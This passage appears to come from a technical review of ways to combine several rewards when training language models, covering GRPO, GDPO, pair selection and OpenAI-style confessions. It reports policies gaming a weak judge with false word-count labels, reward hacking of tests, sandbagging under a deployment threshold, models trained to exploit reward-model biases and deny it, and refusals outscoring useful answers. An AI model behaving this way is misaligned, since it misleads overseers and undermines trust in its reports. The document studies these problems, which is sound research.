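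DRTS raised the average score across four benchmarks by 0.127 and DeltaUCB raised it by 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random selection. On TruthfulQA, DRTS gained 0.143, DeltaUCB 0.137, and random selection 0.056. The new methods used only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs and still outperformed 60,000 randomly selected pairs.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting prompts and answer pairs. The study used *online* DPO, in which the policy being trained writes all the candidate answers during training. The selector first takes the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest gap in β × m(y), the reward implied by DPO. The study tested it on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

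Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and it lengthened each cycle from 9 seconds to 181. In one harmlessness test, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, the model trained with random selection won 85% of comparisons against the starting model, while the one trained with active selection won 66%.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both give evidence against choosing comparisons mainly because a model is unsure about them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also tested three older selection methods, designed to reduce uncertainty or find the best answer, and all three did worse than random selection, with gains of 0.016 to 0.023. The methods that look for the best answer often paired two strong answers, which gave DPO little to learn from.

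The remaining difference is probably due to the candidates. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so a selector can find pairs with wide gaps in quality. Answers from a single policy tend to be closer in quality. The simplest method in *ActiveUltraFeedback* supports this explanation. It always prefers an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, without using a judge, and it had the highest average, 0.137. But its pairs did much worse than random ones for training a reward model.

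The selectors also use different estimates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trains its reward model on a judge's labels, while Oh and colleagues use the policy's implicit rewards. Those rewards are all zero when DPO starts, so at first they can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The papers also measure efficiency differently. *ActiveUltraFeedback* needs fewer labels but generates 30 answers per prompt. Oh and colleagues measure time. They tested only one selector, so their result doesn't rule out other selectors.

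Active selection did help in one respect. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness against a safety-focused reward model, random selection lowered general benchmark scores by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection did not lower them. In one collapsed run, the policy gave only empty answers by step 500, yet its win rate according to the reward model had risen above 70%. Anyone comparing selection methods by that win rate alone would have missed the failure.

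### When the average hides the disagreement

Selecting pairs of answers with a wide gap between their average scores can act as a consensus filter, even if the designer didn't intend one. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* rates each answer on four qualities from 1 to 5 and averages the ratings. If one answer leads by an average of 3 points, its leads add up to 12. Three qualities can contribute at most 12, so the answer can't trail on the fourth. A wider gap leaves less room for a trade-off. Among the migraine answers, the widest gap between averages is 0.067, so selecting for wide gaps would yield nothing useful there.

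Other filters could misclassify the migraine question as easy. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) score each answer with one number, then sort prompts by the average and variance of those scores. They recommend training on the third of the data with high average scores and low variance. On UltraFeedback, DPO on this third gave Llama-3-8B an AlpacaEval win rate of 17.7%, compared with 13.5% for a random third and 18.2% for the full dataset. The high-variance third did worst, at 8.6%. With Mistral-7B, all the subsets scored about the same.

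This is hard to reconcile with the success of wide gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. One reason may be that Lee and colleagues didn't require the best answer in a high-variance group to be good, while DRTS and DeltaUCB usually found a strong answer to pair with a weak one. That can't be the whole explanation, because pairing two strong answers worked badly in *ActiveUltraFeedback* and well for Lee and colleagues. The candidates and the training also differed, so the best gap width is still unknown.

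The four migraine answers range from 0.3 to 1.0 in truthfulness and from 0.1 to 1.0 in harmlessness, but their average scores have a standard deviation of only 0.024, so they would look nearly interchangeable on Lee and colleagues' map. A designer who filters on an average should therefore also calculate the spread of scores for each quality.

### Recording what a filter removes

The most useful record is the share of pairs removed for each quality. The figures below are hypothetical and assume a filter that keeps 9,000 of 30,000 pairs.

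| Deciding quality | Before | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 10,000 | 3,600 | 64% |
| Helpfulness | 10,000 | 4,500 | 55% |
| Harmlessness | 10,000 | 900 | 91% |

The filter removes 70% of the pairs overall, but the cut is uneven, and harmlessness loses most of its data. If the pairs have one combined label and no deciding quality, the designer can count how many of the removed pairs had a chosen answer that scored much worse than the rejected one on some quality, and how many contained a dangerous answer. It's also worth recording how often the chosen answer is a refusal, before and after filtering. In the migraine example, the refusal wins 6 of the 17 comparisons before filtering and 4 of the 5 that remain after it.

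The designer should then train a second policy on a random 9,000 pairs and compare the two on each quality separately. If the filtered policy is more helpful but gives more dangerous answers than the random one, the filter has traded harmlessness for helpfulness without the designer choosing to. A third policy, trained on random pairs in the same proportions as the filtered set (3,600, 4,500 and 900), would help find the cause. If it is as dangerous as the filtered policy, the shortage of harmlessness pairs is probably the cause. If it is safer, the problem is which pairs the filter kept. Each policy should be trained with several random seeds, because a single collapsed run, like those in Oh and colleagues' experiments, could make almost any filter look good.

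## Putting the rewards on a common scale during reinforcement learning

GRPO uses the scores directly, so there are no preference pairs to filter. But adding up scores from several channels is a problem when their scales differ. GRPO computes each answer's advantage relative to the other answers in its group, so a channel affects the update only through the differences between its scores within that group. If one channel's scores vary much more than the others', that channel can dominate the sum even with a small weight.

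### Why the widest spread dominates

Suppose truthfulness has a weight of 0.8 and its scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, while helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Multiplying weight by standard deviation gives 0.04 for truthfulness and 0.08 for helpfulness, so helpfulness has twice as much influence even though its weight is a quarter as large.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version of this. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards,

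correlation between a reward and the advantage = spread of that reward ÷ spread of the total

where each spread is a standard deviation after weighting. In the example above, the correlations are 0.45 for truthfulness and 0.89 for helpfulness. If the rewards are correlated, the formula also includes their covariances, which can help to detect qualities that get worse during training.

The researchers trained small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had started to answer in simple English, which the readability formula scored highly. A judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. When the researchers normalized each reward separately, both scores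 rose slightly and the judge preferred the trained model's translations in 68.8% of comparisons.

Other fixes worked almost as well. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese. A large penalty for this cut the figure to 1.2% and brought GRPO's win rate to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% for separate normalization with the same penalty. For Japanese, the researchers also estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and kept them fixed. This prevented the problem too, which suggests that the rewards need a reasonable scale but not necessarily a new one for every group.

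### NVIDIA's GDPO

In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA introduced group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, or GDPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute the advantage in three steps (they are a different group from the LLM-jp-4 researchers):

1. Apply GRPO's formula to each reward separately, using that reward's own group mean and standard deviation. This gives A₁, A₂ and so on.
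2. Add the results, with any weights: total = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …
3. Normalize over the whole batch of prompts: advantage = (total − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation.

The batch step stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Without it, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge. The designer has to apply the weights to the normalized values, because multiplying a raw reward by 0.1 also makes its standard deviation ten times smaller, so normalization cancels the weight.

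Liu and colleagues' main argument for GDPO is that GRPO discards information. Suppose a group has two answers, and each answer receives two rewards that are either 0 or 1.

| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.707 and +0.707 | −0.707 and +0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.707 and +0.707 | −1.414 and +1.414 |

An answer that wins on both rewards gets the same advantage under GRPO as one that wins on a single reward, while GDPO doubles it. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. The population version used for the migraine answers gives 1 and 2 instead.)

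GDPO doesn't recover all the lost information. With equal weights, both methods give every answer zero advantage if each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards. For example, if three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the normalized rewards cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies a variant of GDPO to image captions, shows that answers with equal totals can get different advantages, but with equal weights this happens only if the rewards have different spreads.

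### The tool-calling, mathematics and coding experiments

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 4,000 tool-calling examples. They used a reward of 0 or 1 for the output format and a reward from −3 to 3 for how well the model's tool calls matched the correct ones. The table gives percentage scores on a standard test, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
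|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Untrained | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | Untrained | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases in the earlier table, giving advantages of 0.5 and 1. But the model trained this way never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's. With the division, a group that ties on correctness still produces a full-sized update for format.

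*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found that the same enlargement can be harmful. Its agents did household tasks in a text-based game, earning 10 for success and a small bonus for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonus differed between attempts, and GRPO scaled those small differences up to the size that differences in success would normally have. With a coefficient of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 on the bonus, the agents learned to predict their surroundings almost perfectly instead of doing the task, and succeeded at most 1% of the time. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored normal performance.

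For mathematics, NVIDIA's researchers gave one point for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, with the percentage of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
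| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

None of the trained models was more accurate than its untrained version here, so GDPO's advantage over GRPO is that it lost less accuracy while shortening the answers. Across five benchmarks and all three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and was less accurate in four. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

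The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B. With rewards for passing tests and for staying within the length limit, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. When the researchers added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's rate of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of answers with bugs was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

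### When one reward is much easier than another

In the mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one. Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a *conditioned reward*, which counts the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold. Here, an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. The table gives DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy, again with the percentage over the length limit in brackets.

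| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) | 53.3 (29.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |
| 0.75 | 51.2 (2.5) | 54.4 (1.5) | 55.5 (38.3) | 56.0 (31.9) |
| 0.50 | 52.1 (2.3) | 53.8 (0.8) | 56.5 (43.8) | 57.7 (32.1) |
| 0.25 | 53.3 (4.9) | 54.7 (3.9) | 56.8 (51.2) | 57.7 (32.8) |

Without the condition, halving the weight hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Violations stayed below 5% even at a quarter of the weight, compared with 85.6% for the untrained model. Lowering the weight did raise accuracy a little. But Liu and colleagues conclude that a weight has to be small enough to offset the whole difference in difficulty between the rewards, and that even then the model may favour the easier one.

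The condition had a much larger effect. The model could no longer earn the length reward by giving a short wrong answer. With GDPO and a weight of 1, accuracy rose above the untrained model's 55.4%, and only 12.3% of answers were too long. The effect of lowering the weight also became more predictable, although with GDPO nearly all the change came from the first reduction.

*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao et al., 2026) combines GDPO with conditioned rewards to train search agents. An agent gets 0.1 for sending several queries at once and another 0.1 if its notes contain the correct answer, but only if its final answer is at least partly right. GDPO normalizes away the small size of these bonuses, so only the weights assigned to them can limit their influence.

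### The migraine answers after normalization

The table shows the results of applying these methods to the four migraine answers, with equal weights and population standard deviations. The GDPO figures are totals before the batch step, and each condition has a threshold of 0.5.

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, helpfulness counts only if both other scores pass | GDPO, other scores count only if helpfulness passes |
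|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (persuasive, false) | 0 | −0.30 | −1.84 | +1.47 |
| B (mostly accurate) | 0 | −0.02 | +1.76 | +1.42 |
| C (refusal) | +1.41 | +0.46 | +1.77 | −4.10 |
| D (dangerous dose) | −1.41 | −0.15 | −1.69 | +1.21 |

The refusal still ranks first under plain GDPO. GDPO rescales the scores and then adds them, so within a single group it amounts to a weighted sum in which each channel's weight is divided by the spread of its scores. Here the resulting weights are 0.38 for truthfulness and 0.31 each for helpfulness and harmlessness, but no choice of weights can put B first.

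GDPO moves the answer with the dangerous dose out of last place because that answer's very low harmlessness score widens the spread of harmlessness scores, which reduces their weight. A designer might want to give harmlessness more weight when one answer is far more dangerous than the rest.

GDPO also reinforces the refusal less than GRPO does. If the three channels are uncorrelated across the rest of the batch, the batch standard deviation is about 1.73, and the refusal's final advantage is 0.27, compared with 1.41 under GRPO. The batch step therefore produces a small update when an answer's strengths and weaknesses nearly cancel.

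Conditioning can change the ranking, but the designer has to decide which reward is easy to earn. If helpfulness is easy because persuasion is easier than accuracy, making it conditional ties B with the refusal, and a slightly higher weight on helpfulness would then put B first. But truthfulness and harmlessness are also easy to earn, by refusing. Making those conditional on helpfulness pushes the refusal far down and puts the persuasive falsehood first.

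### How a small spread enlarges judge noise

Liu and colleagues used rewards that a program can check, so the scores contained little noise. A judge's scores are less reliable, and dividing them by a small spread enlarges their errors. Suppose a judge scores two answers as follows.

| Answer | Truthfulness | Harmlessness | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.80 | 0.90 | +1 | 0 |
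| Dangerous | 0.81 | 0.10 | −1 | 0 |

GRPO reinforces the safe answer, but GDPO produces no learning signal from this group because it weights the truthfulness gap of 0.01 as heavily as the harmlessness gap of 0.80.

The small gap may be noise. If repeated truthfulness scores vary around the values in the table with a standard deviation of 0.05, the judge will reverse the order in about 44% of runs. The safe answer then gets +2 instead of 0, so the update depends largely on chance.

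GRPO can also enlarge noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when rewards trade off against each other, the spread of their total shrinks. The averages of the four migraine answers have a spread of only 0.024. Independent noise of 0.05 on each score would add noise of 0.029 to those averages, which is larger than the real differences between them. GDPO avoids this shrinking spread but is more vulnerable to noise when the answers nearly tie on one channel.

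Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator. In Wang's experiments it was 0.000001, which prevents division by zero but doesn't limit the effect of judge noise. It may be better to set a minimum for the denominator based on how much the judge's scores vary when it rescores the same answer. With a minimum of 0.05, the truthfulness gap in the example would change each total by only 0.1, and the safe answer would lead +0.9 to −0.9. Ichihara and colleagues' fixed scale would also keep small gaps small.

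Some other methods don't fully solve the problem:

- *SCOPE* (2026) keeps only prompts whose average rubric score is between 0.2 and 0.8, where a wide spread is possible. But four answers that all score about 0.5 would pass this filter.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* rescales each criterion within the group but uses a threshold to stop a group of failures from getting full credit. If both answers are above the threshold, it still stretches scores of 0.80 and 0.81 to 0.5 and 1.
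- Group ordinal policy optimization, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, uses only the rank order of the scores, since a reward model's raw numbers may mean little. But ranking also treats a gap of 0.01 like a gap of 0.80.

### Tests with judge scores

Researchers have begun to normalize judge scores separately. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO when a vision-language model scores several aspects of an image, and *JudgePanel* (2026) uses it to train a judge. The clearest test is *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on mathematics with a rule-based check of the answer and a judge that scored the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. It normalized the judge's scores only among correct answers, so polished reasoning couldn't make up for a wrong result.

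On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.3% accuracy with this method and 46.3% with the answer check alone. Multiplying the two rewards and then normalizing the product gave 46.7%, so the gain seems to depend on normalizing the rewards separately. With the judge's scores alone, accuracy peaked at 44.0%, then fell to 2.4% as the policy learned to write long answers that the judge scored 1.

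The answer check kept the training tied to correctness, but a designer who relies on a judge for truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness has no such check. Restricting the judge to correct answers also doesn't remove its noise. If eight answers are all correct and the judge mistakenly gives one 0.5 instead of 1, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also keeps the rubric and accuracy rewards separate, so that errors in the rubric scores don't affect the baseline for accuracy. It caps the rubric's contribution and applies it only to the reasoning step that the judge assessed.

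### Rivals that change the weights

GDPO has not done well in every comparison. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for accuracy and short answers in mathematics. GDPO's average accuracy was 13.4%, compared with 25.8% for the untrained model and 39.0% for a plain sum of the rewards. Adding separately normalized rewards without GDPO's batch step gave 38.8%, so the batch step may have caused the low accuracy, although NVIDIA's researchers found that it made training more stable. In the tool-calling tests, GDPO was 1.7 points more accurate than the plain sum with both models. The main results come from one trained model per method, so an unlucky run could also explain GDPO's low accuracy in mathematics.

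Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, gives more weight to rewards with a wider spread. This cancels the separate normalization and restores the plain sum's ranking within each group. DVAO differs from GRPO in dividing by the sum of the channels' spreads instead of the spread of their total. In the migraine example, the refusal's advantage falls from 1.41 to 0.11. DVAO therefore makes only a small update when the channels conflict and doesn't enlarge small differences on one channel, but the channel with the widest spread can still dominate. DVAO reached 42.2% in the mathematics test.

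Two other methods shift weight towards qualities that still have room to improve. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* multiplies each weight by a power of the distance between the reward's average and its maximum. It was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to criteria scored by a language-model judge, without GDPO's normalization. The better of its two versions beat the best fixed rule on all six benchmarks for each of three models.

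These methods could be dangerous for a harmlessness channel. Suppose 95% of answers score 1 on harmlessness and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.95, while helpfulness averages 0.5. If the weights are proportional to the remaining room for improvement, harmlessness gets a tenth as much weight as helpfulness, even though one answer in 20 is dangerous. A designer who adjusts weights this way should probably keep the harmlessness weight fixed.

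## Keeping a reward separate throughout training

The methods in the previous section all add the rewards together, however they rescale or weight them first. A designer can also leave a reward out of the sum, but it then has to train something other than the answer, such as a second piece of text or a separate policy that the designer later combines with others.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second text, called a *confession*, after its answer. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for the confession. It has three parts:

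- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

The answer's reward, as usual, combines correctness, helpfulness, safety, style and other qualities. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, checking whether its list is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This score trains the confession and never changes the answer's reward.

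Merging the two rewards would penalize the policy for admitting problems with its answer. Suppose the policy gives migraine answer A, which is persuasive but false, and the judge misses the false claim. If one judge scored the answer and the confession together, admitting that the claim had no source would alert the judge and lower the truthfulness score, so the policy would learn to admit nothing.

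Scoring them separately and then adding the scores could also go wrong, as in this made-up example.

| Attempt | Answer's reward | Confession's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive falsehood, then a denial | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Clumsy falsehood, then an admission | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If these two attempts form a GRPO group and the summed reward sets the advantage for every token, the denial gets an advantage of +1 and the admission gets −1, because the denial followed a more persuasive answer. With separate rewards, the admission gets +1 and the denial gets −1, regardless of the answers' rewards.

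In a January 2026 follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line. The policy is rewarded for admitting to a bad answer and also keeps whatever reward that answer earned, unlike someone who reports their own misconduct to a real tip line.

### When honesty earns more than deception

The judge that scores confessions makes mistakes too, so the policy might learn to exploit it as it exploits the judge that scores answers. Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession is usually the easiest way to earn the reward, but they don't claim that this judge is harder to deceive.

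Their example is a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick that exploits the tests works 50% of the time, so the trick earns more. Now suppose that denying the trick in the confession also deceives the judge 50% of the time. If the judge accepts an honest confession with probability p, and an accepted confession earns 1, the expected rewards are

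honest confession: p

false denial: 0.5

Honesty earns more whenever p is above 0.5. Here p probably will be, because the policy's confession can point to the line of code that exploits the tests. The judge then only has to check that line, which is much easier than finding an unknown fault in a long answer. Barak and colleagues expect the most deliberate and serious misbehaviour to be the easiest to prove.

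The argument depends on the judge accepting honest confessions more often than false denials, and both rates can change during training. If the policy learns to write denials that succeed 80% of the time, an honest confession that the judge accepts 70% of the time earns less reward on average. Some faults are also hard to prove. A policy that gave a migraine dose without looking it up can point to the missing search, but one that exaggerated its confidence has no such evidence.

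### An experiment with a judge that couldn't count

OpenAI's researchers tested the argument by using a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One asked for a letter from a famous chef that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the policy learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right.

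As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the word limits. But the share of answers that broke the limits and were followed by an admission rose to nearly 100% of all such answers, even though the same weak model was scoring the confessions. In the chef example, the confession stated that the sentences weren't the required lengths, despite their labels.

Barak and colleagues report that confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had followed the instructions, so the policy wasn't confessing every time, which would score 100% on this measure. The experiment had no control run that trained the answers against the weak judge without training the confessions, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the confession reward. Some of it could have come from training the answers, because a policy that has learned a trick might also get better at describing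 it.

### Results on other evaluations

OpenAI also tested confessions on evaluations that were unlike the training data and were designed to provoke misbehaviour such as hacking tests, inventing facts and scheming. On average, the policy broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

This figure is hard to interpret without the rate of misbehaviour, because it seems to be a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the policy misbehaved in half of its answers, it failed to confess about 9% of its faults, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it failed to confess 44%.

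In January, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. A separate model, which had a definition of the bad behaviour in each evaluation, sorted the confessions into five types:

- The confession names the behaviour as the reason the answer failed an objective.
- It mentions the behaviour elsewhere, without counting it as a failure.
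- It is unsure whether the behaviour happened.
- It doesn't mention the behaviour.
- It denies the behaviour.

Training made the first type much more common and expressions of uncertainty rarer when the behaviour had occurred. It changed little when the behaviour hadn't occurred, since most of those confessions were already correct.

This is an improvement, but not clearly one in honesty. The evaluations gave the policy a reason to misbehave in its answer, but not to lie about it afterwards. A confession that changes from "unsure" to "failed" may be more thorough rather than more honest. A better test would use situations where the policy lies in its confessions before training.

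Results on one evaluation seemed to get worse after training. It tested for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the policy that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Fewer confessions counted as full admissions after training, but Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline. In these, the policy admitted to wrong answers but didn't say that their purpose was to stay under the threshold.

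Omitting the purpose matters more than the word "borderline" suggests. Any model gets some questions wrong, so a reader told only that the answers were incorrect can't tell sandbagging from ordinary error.

### What confessions leave out

Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The policy with the weak judge kept mislabelling its sentences while its confessions disclosed this. A developer can use a confession to hold back an answer or send it to a person for review. But lowering the answer's reward because of a confession merges the two rewards again and gives the policy an incentive to hide its faults.

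OpenAI found that nearly all the missed faults came from honest confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the policy hadn't noticed its mistake. If the policy believes the false claim in migraine answer A, it can honestly report that the answer was accurate, so a designer who uses confessions still needs a truthfulness channel that checks claims against evidence.

A confession's fixed structure also limits what it can reveal. A policy may answer every question honestly and still omit something nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues expect monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, to be better at finding such surprises. In an early comparison of how well monitors detect the influence of things like hints, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Confessions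 may still be useful if future models reason in ways people can't read, because they also worked when the policy wrote no chain of thought.

The judge doesn't need access to the right answer, so OpenAI can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as special safety tests. So far, it has done this only on a small scale.

### Separate parameters for the honest report

Confessions have a separate reward, but training a model to confess updates the same parameters that produce its answers, so this training could still change the answers.

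Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, avoid this by putting the honest reviewer in an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer, so the reviewer can't affect the answers, however cautious it becomes. Dietz and colleagues trained the adapter on written reviews, not with a reward.

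They tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as supposedly higher scores for answers that put country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer that the reviewer classified correctly.

| Reviewer | Answers showing a bias | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|
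| The same model, no adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary Llama reading the answers | 46.1 | 98.3 |
| The same model, best adapter | 96.6 | 95.3 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that the adapter uses information the model has about its own training, since an outsider would not recognize an invented bias. In many cases the review named the bias. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four review prompts, so the figures probably overstate the results slightly.

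### Averaging policies after training

Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to separate this way because both are qualities of the same answer. A designer can still train a separate policy for each and then combine the policies.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the parameter averaging that Paunova describes. With two rewards, it works like this:

parameters of the mixture = λ × first policy + (1 − λ) × second policy

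The designer picks the averaging weight λ, between 0 and 1, after training. If both policies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, the averaged policy tends to score at least as high on each reward as the average of the two policies' scores. Otherwise, averaging two neural networks could easily produce a useless one.

Rame and colleagues compared this averaging with training a new policy for each weighting of the rewards. They tested both methods on summarization with LLaMA-7B, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Averaging the policies from two training runs gave about the same range of trade-offs as training a separate policy for each weighting, which took much more compute. Separate training did slightly better on news articles, and averaging did slightly better on Reddit posts.

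*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging specialist policies for helpfulness and harmlessness gave worse trade-offs than training a single policy on both. Each specialist reached the highest score on its own reward, but the averages suffered because each did badly on the reward it hadn't trained on.

Gupta and colleagues trained a single policy with the reward weights written into the prompt, for example 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. The policy wrote two answers, and the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards became the chosen answer for DPO. They varied the weights during training, which taught the policy to respond to different weights later. This method still combines the rewards into a sum, but the designer no longer has to commit to one set of weights.

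### PRISM: combining the policies' predictions

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* introduced PRISM in July 2026. PRISM trains a *positive policy* for each reward and one *negative policy* that learns to imitate failures of any kind. The policies all use the same language model but differ in their *prefix*, a short series of learned inputs placed alongside the prompt.

At each step, every policy gives a score to each possible next token. PRISM combines these scores:

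combined score = α₁ × first positive + α₂ × second positive + … − γ × negative

The α weights set the balance between rewards, and γ sets how strongly the combined policy avoids failures, with α₁ + α₂ + … − γ = 1. The combined policy generates the answers during training, and GRPO then updates each positive policy using only that policy's own reward. The negative policy's update changes only its prefix, so that learning to fail doesn't damage the shared model.

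PRISM's derivation starts from a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty that is large when any one reward is low. If every policy were optimal, combining them would give the same result as training on that total. So PRISM changes how training reaches a trade-off and when the designer picks it, but apart from the penalty it has the same limits as a weighted sum.

The migraine answers show how much the penalty matters. Here the positive weights are equal, and the penalty is 1 minus the answer's lowest score, which is simpler than the paper's rule.

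| Answer | γ = 0 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (persuasive, false) | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.663 |
| B (mostly accurate) | 0.667 | 0.680 | 0.693 |
| C (refusal) | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.680 |
| D (dangerous dose) | 0.633 | 0.620 | 0.607 |

Without the penalty, the refusal ranks first, as it does under any equal-weight sum. It still ranks first by a narrow margin at γ = 0.05, the value the researchers used when they tested different weights. At γ = 0.1, answer B ranks first.

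The researchers compared PRISM with a plain sum, a product and GDPO's normalized sum. The largest difference was with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, trained on science questions with one reward for the correct answer and one for the required format. The table gives percentages on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
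| Sum | 17.0 | 29.5 | 6.3 |
| Product | 27.7 | 30.8 | 9.6 |
| GDPO | 26.3 | 28.4 | 8.7 |
| PRISM | 81.3 | 33.0 | 28.4 |

Most of the improvement is in format. The model trained with PRISM answered ten more of the test's 448 questions correctly than the one trained with the product. The larger Qwen2.5-3B learned the format under every method, and PRISM's overall lead on that model was only 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports a lead of 8.0 points, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match its components, and correcting that average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

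PRISM's gains in helpfulness and safety were consistent but small. On one set of prompts, it scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, against 3.03 and 3.49 for the plain sum. On another, its average lead was 0.04. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered strict accuracy in a tool-calling test from 36.2% to 34.4%, which is some evidence that separation itself helps.

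The separation is only partial, though. All the positive policies update the same underlying model, so training on one reward can still interfere with another. Running several policies at once also takes more computation per token, although with three rewards the time per response rose only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds.

### LambdaMix: adapters trained to be mixed

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, address the problem that Gupta and colleagues found with specialists. Their method, LambdaMix, gives each reward its own adapter but trains the adapters together:

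1. Pick a pair of weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
2. Add 0.7 of the first adapter and 0.3 of the second to the fixed model.
3. Have this mixture write eight answers to each prompt, and score them on both rewards.
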